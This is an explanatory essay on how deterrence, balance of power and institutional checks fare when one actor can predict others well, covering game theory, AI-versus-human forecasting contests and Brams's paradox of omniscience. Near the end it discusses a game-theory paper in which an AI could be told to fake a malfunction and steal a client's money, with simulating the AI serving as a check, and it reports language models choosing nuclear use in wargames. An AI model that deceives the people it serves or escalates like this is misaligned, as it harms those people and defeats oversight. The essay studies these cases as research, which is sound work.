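# Deterrence and balance of power when one actor can predict the others well

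## How deterrence, balance of power and institutional checks are supposed to work

Deterrence, the balance of power and the separation of powers are meant to restrain an actor that might otherwise take what it wants. In deterrence, a state threatens a rival with consequences for attacking. Under a balance of power, weaker states hold back the strongest one by combining against it. Under a separation of powers, a constitution divides government among offices whose holders can obstruct one another. These arrangements work mostly by leading actors to foresee the consequences and hold back, so that the rival does not attack, the coalition does not have to fight and the president does not have to use the veto.

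### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) describes deterrence as keeping someone, usually another state, from taking a step that the deterrer opposes. Strategists distinguish two methods. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by placing enough troops in its path. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty, such as nuclear retaliation or severe sanctions, that would outweigh the attacker's gains even if the attack succeeded. Most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker can count the troops in front of it, whereas punishment depends on a decision that the defender has yet to make. In practice, most states mix the two, as the RAND Corporation study *What Deters and Why* (2018) points out.

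The basic condition for deterrence compares two products. In the form that the reference article *Deterrence theory* gives, a challenger holds back when

probability of a response × cost of the response > probability of success × gain from success.

The right-hand side is the challenger's expected gain. Suppose a state is thinking of seizing a province worth 10 to it and gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of 8. If the defender's response would inflict a loss of 40, the state holds back when it thinks the probability of that response is above 20 per cent. The defender can lower this threshold to 10 per cent through denial, by building fortifications that halve the chance of success and so cut the expected gain to 4. It can also reach 10 per cent through punishment, by doubling the loss its response would inflict to 80. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence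 by Denial and by Punishment*, models how a defender should split its military resources between the two.

The short formula leaves out the value of doing nothing. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) includes it by having the challenger compare the expected value of defiance with that of compliance, which may itself be painful. If the state in the example expects to lose 4 by holding back, perhaps because it fears slow decline, the defender can deter it only if it believes the probability of a response is above 30 per cent. If it expects to lose 32 or more, even the certainty of a response will not deter it. Japan in 1941 looks like such a case. On Mazarr's account, its leaders believed that they faced national ruin if they did not act, and they persuaded themselves that they could win.

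Scholars disagree about how closely real leaders follow such a calculation. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, whose work *What Deters and Why* discusses, traced most crises to foreign and domestic threats that leaders thought only an aggressive policy could overcome, and he doubted that deterrence could do much about such motives. Paul Huth, studying cases in which an attack on a third party seemed imminent, found that the defender's short-term military and diplomatic moves did affect how crises ended. The choice of cases may bias this debate. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, observes that much of the empirical work deals with immediate deterrence, the effort to stop a particular attack in a crisis, when deterrence is already close to failing. General deterrence, in which the rival has stopped seriously considering an attack, leaves much less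 to study. Even if Lebow's doubts about deterrence are justified, a leader whom threats cannot move may still be easy to predict.

### Capability, resolve and credibility

Capability is the means to carry out a threat. Resolve is the willingness to accept the losses and risks of doing so. Credibility is how strongly the other side believes that the threatener has both and will act.

Credibility is a belief held by the challenger, so a defender can have the means and the will to respond and still fail to deter. The United States fought after North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it had not made clear beforehand that it would, and neither aggressor was deterred because neither expected it. Schaub points to a speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, and to a meeting at which Ambassador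 April Glaspie failed to convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States might defend Kuwait by force.

Resolve is harder to observe than capability, and Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives it an exact meaning for a confrontation between nuclear states. Each side can back down, or it can hang on while the danger of catastrophe grows. A state's resolve is the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster. Accepting a risk *r* in order to win is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and backing down is worth −*s*. The two are equal when

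*r* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*),

and that value of *r* is the state's resolve. With *w* = 10, *s* = 5 and *d* = 140, it comes to 10 per cent. If the cost of submitting rises to 20, because the dispute now concerns the state's own territory, say, resolve doubles to 20 per cent. Two states with identical arsenals can therefore differ a good deal in how far they will go.

Nuclear weapons also make a state's largest threat hard to believe, a problem Powell places at the centre of the subject. When both sides have second-strike forces, meaning weapons able to survive a first attack and retaliate, a state that carried out that threat would cause its own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state raises the risk of a war that neither side would deliberately start.

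The difficulty grows when the threat is meant to protect another country. During the Cold War, people asked whether an American president would really sacrifice New York for Paris. The North Atlantic Treaty did not quite promise this, since Article 5 calls on each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". Mazarr explains the wording as a compromise between European governments, which wanted a nearly automatic response, and the US Congress, which wanted to keep its war powers.

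### The balance of power

Balance-of-power theory holds that when no single state can dominate the rest, states will preserve that situation by combining against whichever of them is strongest. For example, a state of strength 5 can defeat either of two neighbours of strength 3, but not both at once. It has reason to leave both alone if it expects them to join forces, but their combined strength does not deter it from attacking one if it expects the other to stand aside.

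The combination need not be military. The historian Paul Schroeder, cited in *What Deters and Why*, argued that after the Vienna settlement of 1815 the European powers restrained one another largely through the prospect of isolation, because a government that behaved recklessly could expect to lose its standing and influence among the others. He thought this was highly effective in many cases.

Equal strength alone has a poorer record of preventing war. By the measures that critics of balance-of-power theory used, both world wars were fought between roughly equal sides. Later versions of the theory also required that war bring heavy losses, which makes the theory similar to deterrence. The strongest state still has to estimate who will oppose it and how much it would lose by fighting them.

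### The separation of powers

The classic statement of the constitutional version is *The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788), probably written by James Madison as part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. It starts from the problem that written boundaries between legislature, executive and courts do not enforce themselves. Madison's remedy was to give the people who run each department the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He did not want to rely on virtue, and an official who defends the powers of the office out of ambition will do so whether or not he is virtuous.

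Madison argues that members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. He makes an exception for the appointment of judges, because the post needs special qualifications and permanent tenure soon frees judges from any sense of obligation to those who appointed them. Elections remain the main control on government, and these devices supplement them. Because the legislature predominates in a republic, Madison would split it into two houses chosen in different ways and strengthen the executive.

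Madison had doubts about an absolute veto, the obvious way to strengthen the executive. An executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The first doubt concerns credibility, because a legislature that expects the executive not to use his veto can ignore it even though he has it. Madison's means and motives correspond fairly closely to capability and resolve, although he wrote about officials who resist encroachments and said little about what an encroaching party expects beforehand.

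Political scientists call that missing step an anticipated reaction, meaning a response that shapes behaviour because others expect it, without having to occur. A legislature drops a clause because it foresees a veto, so no veto is recorded. The strongest state in a balance of power leaves a neighbour alone for a similar reason. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Schelling defined a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects you to do. Deterrence, balance of power and institutional checks all fit this definition, and all three can fail if the expectation is missing or wrong.

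### Some game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. According to the reference article *Game theory*, RAND took it up in the mid-twentieth century partly because it might apply to nuclear strategy. A game has players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes this as each player acting in the best way given his beliefs about the others, with those beliefs being correct.

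For example, suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and an attacker must pick one. The northern pass leads to the richer valley. In each cell, the attacker's payoff comes first.

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes north | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Attacker goes south | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the attacker goes north, the defender's best response is to guard the north. The attacker then does better by going south, the defender responds by guarding the south, and the cycle repeats. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans that choose among actions at random with set probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

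Here the defender guards the north two times in three. Going north then succeeds one time in three for a prize of 2, and going south succeeds two times in three for a prize of 1, so either route is worth ⅔ to the attacker. The attacker goes north only one time in three, despite the larger prize there. At that frequency the defender is indifferent between the passes, since guarding either one means an average loss of ⅔. Knowing these odds does not help the attacker, because both routes are worth the same to it, though it would benefit greatly from knowing which pass the defender has picked that day.

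In this game, a side does better if it moves second and sees its opponent's move than if both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. If the defender must post its guards in full view, it guards the north, the attacker goes south, and the attacker gains 1 instead of an average of ⅔. If the attacker must march in full view, the defender meets it and the attacker gains nothing.

In other games, moving first is an advantage. American troops in Cold War Europe could not have held off a full Soviet offensive. But the strategist Glenn Snyder, whose work Mazarr draws on, argued in 1959 that forces too weak for a full defence still helped to deter an attack. Once the troops were in place, the United States had made its move, and Moscow had to decide whether to invade knowing that this would mean killing Americans.

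Analysts use backward induction to solve games in which players move in turn and can see earlier moves. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes it as finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and working back to the start. When a defender threatens retaliation, the last move is the defender's decision, after an attack, whether to retaliate. If the defender would rather give way at that point, a challenger who reasons this far has no reason to believe the threat.

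### Foresight and opacity

Predictability can strengthen deterrence, but it can also put one side at a disadvantage. Freedman writes that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines and clear messages about what will follow if someone crosses them, and Korea and Kuwait support his view. In Powell's model, if two nuclear states each know the other's resolve exactly, no crisis occurs, because the less resolute state sees that it would lose and gives way at the outset. The resulting peace is on terms that suit the more resolute state. In the game of the two passes, the defender's only protection is that the attacker cannot tell which pass the defender has chosen.

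Freedman and Powell both describe situations in which each party knows, or could know, about the other. These mechanisms may work differently when one party can predict the others' choices far better than they can predict its own. Which of them work only if the parties cannot fully predict each other?

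## What it means to predict an actor well, and how well it can be done

Whether a mechanism still works when one side can predict the other depends on exactly what that side can predict. The predictor is the party that can foresee the others' choices, and the predicted party is the one whose choices it foresees. The predictor may know what the predicted party is about to do, or how it would respond to something the predictor has not yet done. In either case, the predictor may know the actual choice or only the probability of each possible choice.

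### Moves, reactions, odds and outcomes

In the game of the two passes, an attacker that knows only that the defender guards the north two days in three can average a gain of no more than ⅔. If it also knows each morning which pass the defender has picked, it can attack the other one. It then gains 1 on days when the guards are in the north and 2 on days when they are in the south, for an average of 1⅓, twice as much as before. The attacker still averages 1 if it identifies the guarded pass correctly only three days in four and the defender keeps to its usual odds.

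An attacker that foresees a move knows what the other side will do before responding, so in effect it moves second. Foreseeing a reaction means knowing how the other side would respond to each possible act, so the predictor can move first and choose the act that will draw the best response. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy considered an airstrike and an invasion before he settled on a naval blockade, and to compare them he needed some view of how Moscow would respond to each. Only the Soviet response to the blockade could be observed. Forecasts of reactions are harder to check than forecasts of moves because most of them concern acts that nobody takes.

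Some uncertainty remains however well the predictor knows its rival. Bueno de Mesquita distinguishes uncertainty about the players, such as what they want and what they can do, from random shocks, such as a leader's sudden death or a natural disaster. Studying the rival reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but it does not let the predictor foresee when a shock will occur.

Prediction also differs from detection. A satellite photograph of tanks moving towards a border is evidence of an order already given, and most intelligence on weapons programmes is likewise evidence of past decisions. A predictor claims to know the choice before the order is given. That gives it more time to respond, but the predicted party also has more time to change its mind.

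### Why "95 per cent accurate" can mislead

Suppose one crisis in 1,000 leads to an attack, and a warning system is right 95 per cent of the time, both in crises that lead to an attack and in crises that do not. Out of 100,000 crises, 100 lead to an attack, and the system raises the alarm in 95 of them. It also raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9 per cent, are correct.

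Such an alarm still raises the probability of an attack nearly nineteenfold, from 0.1 per cent. That may justify a closer look or a higher state of readiness, but it would be a very poor reason to strike first. For half the alarms to be correct, the system would have to raise a false alarm in fewer than one peaceful crisis in 1,000. A system that never raised the alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it would be useless. If half of all crises led to an attack, 95 per cent of the original system's alarms would be correct. The same skill is therefore far more useful for predicting common choices, such as how a legislator votes, than for predicting rare ones.

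Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of alarms, and the standard way to grade them is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

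Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. A forecaster who gave every crisis in the example a 0.1 per cent chance of attack would score about 0.001, which looks almost perfect, but would never have warned of an attack. An attacker who knew only the defender's exact odds at the two passes would score 0.22, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent. No forecast based on the odds alone could do better, because the defender chooses at random.

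### AI forecasters against human ones

The best recent evidence on forecasting comes from contests between AI systems and skilled people. In FutureEval, a series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI bots and professional human forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the bot-only questions and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. Typical questions concerned how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date.

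The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros in each round of the comparison (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
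| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the two 2026 rounds is too small to distinguish from luck. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros kept more of an advantage in individual comparisons, where nine of the ten beat every bot in spring and four did so in summer.

By then an AI had already won a more open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. It won on 5 September 2026, the first AI to do so, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock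 Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with new systems on new questions. It acknowledged that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

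Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters in that comparison had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The company also cited the Pros' large lead at Metaculus, which has since nearly disappeared.

It also objected that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 2026 and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they had seen. Anyone can look up a market price, so a state that only matched it would gain no advantage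 over its rivals.

The FutureEval rounds are better evidence on this point because the bots could not see the Pros' answers. They also avoid a flaw in many earlier claims of superhuman forecasting, which were based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, explains that a model may have seen the answer in its training data or in a search result with the wrong date, and that telling it to pretend not to know the answer does not work.

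This evidence suggests that AI systems now forecast public events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. It is weaker evidence that one party will foresee far more than the others, because good forecasts have become cheap and rivals can buy them too. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecaster report costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI service costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A lasting advantage would probably have to come from something the rival lacks, such as secret information or a much better model.

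Most tournament questions also concern what will happen, but a predictor often needs to know what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute. That test was about a year old, and the institute's experts expected gradual improvement, but they still rated AI systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

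A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. A government might learn that war follows 30 per cent of its mobilisations. If it mobilises mainly when war already looks likely, the figure does not show that mobilising causes wars. The institute has been using the strategy game Freeciv to test how well AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation. In the game, unlike in a real crisis, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

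### Models of bargaining, of choice and of leaders

Other researchers have tried to predict the decision-makers themselves. Bueno de Mesquita's best-known forecasting model starts from experts' estimates of what each person or group with a stake in a decision wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. The model then calculates how the bargaining among them should end. It is usually credited with about 90 per cent accuracy, a figure that goes back to the CIA's experience with an early version in the 1980s. Critics have objected that outsiders cannot reproduce much of this record, because parts of it are classified and the later software is proprietary. If informed observers would have guessed most of those outcomes anyway, the model also adds less than the figure suggests, and much of the accuracy may come from the experts who supply the estimates.

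In his own account of the Soviet collapse, the economy declined for years without endangering the leadership, until a small further decline left too little to sustain the system. Thresholds like this also make prediction difficult, because a slight error about the inputs can produce a completely wrong forecast.

Forecasts of armed conflict have a similar problem. In May 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-based questions, which include some drawn from ACLED, a database of violent events. Recent fighting is a good guide to further fighting in the same place, so a forecaster can do fairly well during a war by relying on past figures. A new war in a peaceful region is much closer to the one-in-1,000 case.

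Psychologists have much more data than students of war. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on this work, the training data included over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

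Centaur's predictions, though better, still leave a good deal of uncertainty about what a person will choose. In an experiment called the two-step task, people repeatedly choose between two options, and some plan ahead while others repeat whatever paid off last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average error on this task, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.51. If that is an average per choice in natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 60 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

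Most of Centaur's critics object that it predicts behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it, but a predictor may not care as long as the forecasts are right. A predictor has more reason to worry about the results of *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which compared Centaur's predictions of human choices with its own behaviour on the same tasks. On a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it took the test itself, it stuck to the old rule far more often than people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes, however, that Centaur's own play in the two-step task did reproduce the human mixture of strategies. To forecast how a rival would behave over several rounds of a crisis, a predictor has to let the model play the rival's part, because there are no real choices yet to correct it along the way.

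Intelligence agencies have begun to use models in this way. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a tool that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It extends the agency's long-standing practice of profiling leaders to predict their behaviour. The report gives no figure for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* adds that the CIA would not disclose the technology behind them. The tool is evidence that the agency wants such predictions, but there is no public evidence that they are accurate.

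When language models play national leaders in wargames, their decisions can depend heavily on the game's design. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of nuclear states in crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, according to League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). League and Dawson ran a similar game, in which models played two nuclear states with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side, Red, had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in a third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

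League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They say they cannot tell which difference mattered. But an analyst using these games to predict whether a real leader would use nuclear weapons could have gotten opposite answers depending on which aims she told the model the leader had, and those aims are often what she is trying to find out.

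### From common choices to a few leaders in rare crises

Leaders may be easier to predict than participants in an experiment. They leave decades of speeches and decisions, and former colleagues write memoirs about them. An AI system can read far more of this material than a team of analysts can. Advisers, laws and domestic rivals also limit what leaders can do, and much of what a government does in a crisis follows existing plans.

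The closest thing in the tournament literature to a test of how well an actor can be predicted concerns the US Federal Reserve. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times comparison in which an AI system, relying heavily on market prices, forecast the Fed's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. About a week before a cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put its probability at 100 per cent, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90. All three were close to right about what a small group of officials would do. But the Fed meets on a published timetable and usually prepares the markets for its decisions. A government planning a surprise attack hides its timing and intentions, and a government that is bluffing wants its rival to make the wrong forecast.

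Because crises are rare, it is also very hard to learn how accurate a predictor is. Suppose a system has correctly predicted what a leader did in all ten of the leader's past crises. By the usual statistical standard, that record is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74 per cent. Ruling out an accuracy below 95 per cent would take 59 correct predictions in a row, which is more nuclear crises than any leader faces. Analysts can add cases by pooling many leaders and countries, but they must then assume that those leaders resemble the one they want to predict.

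High accuracy seems plausible for choices that actors make often, in public and under stable rules, such as votes and interest-rate decisions. There is currently no good evidence that anyone can predict a particular leader's decision to go to war that accurately. A government may still believe that it can and act on that belief, and its rivals may also believe that it can.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

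Unlike a planet, a government may change its behaviour after reading a forecast of it. If the attacker at the two passes announces a correct forecast that the defender will guard the north today, and the defender believes the attacker will act on it, the defender moves to the south and the forecast becomes wrong. Social scientists call this a self-defeating forecast.

A public forecast can still be right if it accounts for the reaction it causes. Suppose a country has a 40 per cent chance of being attacked without a public forecast. If a forecast is published, the country reinforces its border, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast reduce the real probability by 6 points. A published forecast of 40 per cent would reduce the probability to 16 per cent and so be wrong, while a forecast of 25 per cent would reduce it to 25 per cent and be right. The forecaster can find this number only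 by knowing how the country will react.

Sometimes no forecast stays correct once the country has reacted to it. Suppose the country ignores any forecast below 30 per cent, which leaves the real probability at 40 per cent, and sends its whole reserve to the border at 30 or above, which cuts the real probability to 5 per cent. Every forecast below 30 is then too low, and every forecast of 30 or more is too high. Governments often face all-or-nothing decisions of this kind, such as whether to mobilise.

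Warnings are also hard to score because they can prevent the attacks they predict. If a forecaster gives an attack an 80 per cent chance and the defender prevents it because of the warning, the forecaster gets a bad Brier score of 0.64 for what may have been an excellent forecast. Some of the false alarms in a warning system's record may be attacks that the alarm stopped, but analysts can rarely tell which.

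A forecast can also make violence more likely. Bueno de Mesquita gives the example of a militant group that values a negotiated deal at 100, being ignored or suppressed at 0, and another act of terrorism at 40. If the group thinks the government is equally likely to compromise or to suppress it, offering to negotiate is worth 50, so it makes the offer. The government then announces that it never negotiates with terrorists, and the group raises its estimate of the chance of suppression to 70 per cent. Offering to negotiate is now worth 30, so the group attacks again. The government has become easier to predict, and both sides may be worse off.

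A predictor can avoid some of these effects by keeping its forecasts secret, but it has to act on them to gain anything, and its rival can see what it does. If an attacker and a defender each chose a pass at random, with the odds that suit them best, they would choose different passes on five days in nine. Ten such misses in a row would happen by luck only about three times in 1,000, so a defender who had suffered them would have good reason to suspect that the attacker knew its choices in advance.

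## When foreseeing a rival's move is a disadvantage

In the game of the two passes, an attacker that foresees where the guards will stand can only gain. That game is zero-sum: whatever one side wins, the other loses. Most confrontations between states aren't zero-sum, because both sides would lose from a war. In some of these games, a party that foresees its rival's move does worse than it would without foresight, if the rival knows about it.

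### Chicken

The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves. The second best is for both to swerve, the third is to swerve alone, and the worst is a crash. The payoffs below score these outcomes from 4 down to 1, with the predictor's payoff first.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
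|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the predictor foresees that the rival will swerve, it goes straight and gets 4. If it foresees that the rival will go straight, it swerves, because 2 is better than 1. The rival can work this out too, so it goes straight and gets 4 instead of swerving and getting 2. The predictor then swerves and gets 2, which any driver can guarantee itself without foresight by always swerving.

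Without prediction, Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves half the time, they crash in one encounter out of four, and each averages 2.5 points. With foresight, the predictor therefore scores half a point less than if both drivers had chosen at random, and 2 points less than if the rival had swerved. The predictor's score stays the same only if it would have swerved anyway.

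Foresight helps the predictor if the rival does not know about it. Against an unsuspecting rival that swerves half the time, the predictor gets 4 on half the occasions and 2 on the others, for an average of 3. Foresight therefore raises the predictor's average by half a point when it is secret, but lowers it by the same amount when the rival knows about it. A state that wants to deter usually has reason to advertise its strength, but a predictor in Chicken has reason to hide its foresight. The predictor may not be able to keep the secret for long, because a long run of encounters without a crash would look as suspicious as the defender's run of misses at the two passes.

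A predictor that foresees reactions can do much better. It knows that the rival would swerve on seeing that the predictor could only go straight. So the predictor throws its steering wheel out of the window where the rival can see, the rival swerves, and the predictor gets a payoff of 4.

Even imperfect foresight can be a handicap. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q* and always acts on its forecast. Going straight gives the rival an average of 1 + 3*q*, and swerving gives it 3 − *q*, so going straight is the better choice whenever *q* is above 50 per cent. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion of a closely related game, gives the same threshold.

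The threshold depends on how bad the crash is. If a crash is worth −95 instead of 1, going straight is the better choice only when the predictor is right more than 98 per cent of the time. A nuclear crisis is much closer to this version. There is little evidence of such accuracy, so a government that refused to back down against a nuclear rival because it trusted the rival to predict this would be taking an enormous risk. The predictor's disadvantage is more plausible in disputes over trade or fishing rights, where a collision is bad but both sides survive it.

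The same discussion describes a game in which a person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount it wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would earn it nothing. The person only needs to know that the predictor is good at predicting and wants the money. One commenter compares this to Chicken, where a car with a rock on the accelerator would also beat an intelligent driver.

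### The paradox of omniscience

Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, called the disadvantage of foreseeing a rival's move the paradox of omniscience. He was applying game theory to theology, and his predictor is a "superior being" who faces an ordinary person. The paradox occurs when the superior being foresees the person's choice, the person knows this, and the person then gets his best outcome while the superior being gets less than its own best. Brams excluded games in which one player's dominant strategy, meaning a strategy that is better whatever the other player does, would lead to the same outcome anyway.

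There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank all four outcomes without ties. Brams found the paradox in six of them, Chicken and five others. In the other five, both sides like two of the outcomes and dislike the rest, but each has a different favourite. Two allies might each want to fight under their own general but prefer the other's general to a divided command. An ally that knows its partner will foresee its choice and adapt can insist on its own general. The predictor's loss here may be small, since it still gets one of the two good outcomes.

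Brams found a weaker form of the paradox in two other games, where the person gets only his second-best outcome and the superior being its third-best, although a different outcome would be better for both. In a game that fits this description, a small state decides whether to join a strong state's trade bloc, and the strong state decides whether to treat it fairly or squeeze it. The strong state's payoff is listed first.

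| | Small state joins | Small state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state is fair | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Strong state squeezes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side can foresee the other's choice, the small state joins, because joining is better for it whether the strong state squeezes it or treats it fairly. The strong state then squeezes it and gets a payoff of 4. If the strong state can foresee the small state's choice, the small state knows that it will be squeezed and get 2 if it joins, but will be treated fairly and get 3 if it stays out. It stays out, and the strong state's payoff falls from 4 to 2. Both would prefer that the small state join and be treated fairly, but the strong state would always squeeze a member whose entry it had foreseen.

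The six games may matter more than their share of the 78 suggests, because real disputes are not a random draw from that list and Chicken is a common model of crises. Chicken may not fit every crisis, though, and Brams argued that a different game fits the Cuban missile crisis better. In *Superior Beings*, he describes his results as conceptual guides without any empirical support. Foresight also protects a player from some mistakes. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), for example, points out that an omniscient player could never fall into the trap in which people who each try to do the best for the other leave everyone worse off.

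Brams's remedy was to change the rules. In his theory of moves, the players' first choices only set a starting position, after which either can change course and the other can respond. Suppose the rival is going straight and the predictor has chosen to swerve. The predictor can switch to going straight, which puts both on course for a crash. The rival would get 1 from crashing and 2 from swerving, so it swerves and the predictor gets 4. A rival that foresees this will swerve before the predictor switches, accepting 3 rather than ending up with 2. Once both have swerved, neither wants to go straight again, because the other could then go straight too and force it to give way.

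This remedy works only if the players can enter the worst outcome and then leave it. Governments can do that in a tariff war, and perhaps while mobilising troops, but not after a nuclear exchange. The remedy also tends to favour whichever player is stronger or quicker, so it partly replaces the advantage of being foreseen with the advantage of being quick.

### When prediction has a price

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) take an ordinary two-player game and give one player the extra option of simulating the other, which subtracts an amount *c* from the simulator's payoff. Brams's superior being foresees everything with no such deduction. The simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice, and the simulator then makes its best response. The other player knows that simulation is possible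 but cannot tell whether it is happening. Kovařík and colleagues had AI agents in mind, because anyone who has an AI's source code could run it to see what it would do.

In one example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could tell the AI to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she declines and neither side gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides.

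Alice will not simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always be honest, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. If she never simulated, Bobble would steal. So in equilibrium both randomize. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble steals. In thousands of dollars, blind trust is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* to Alice, and simulation is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7, because she walks away whenever the simulation reveals a theft. She is indifferent between the two when *d* is 7 per cent. Bobble earns 25 by being honest and 150 by stealing when Alice trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent when she trusts it blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

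The old result is also still possible. If Bobble is honest less than 28 per cent of the time, the simulation is not worthwhile for Alice, and she walks away without running it. So the ability to simulate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

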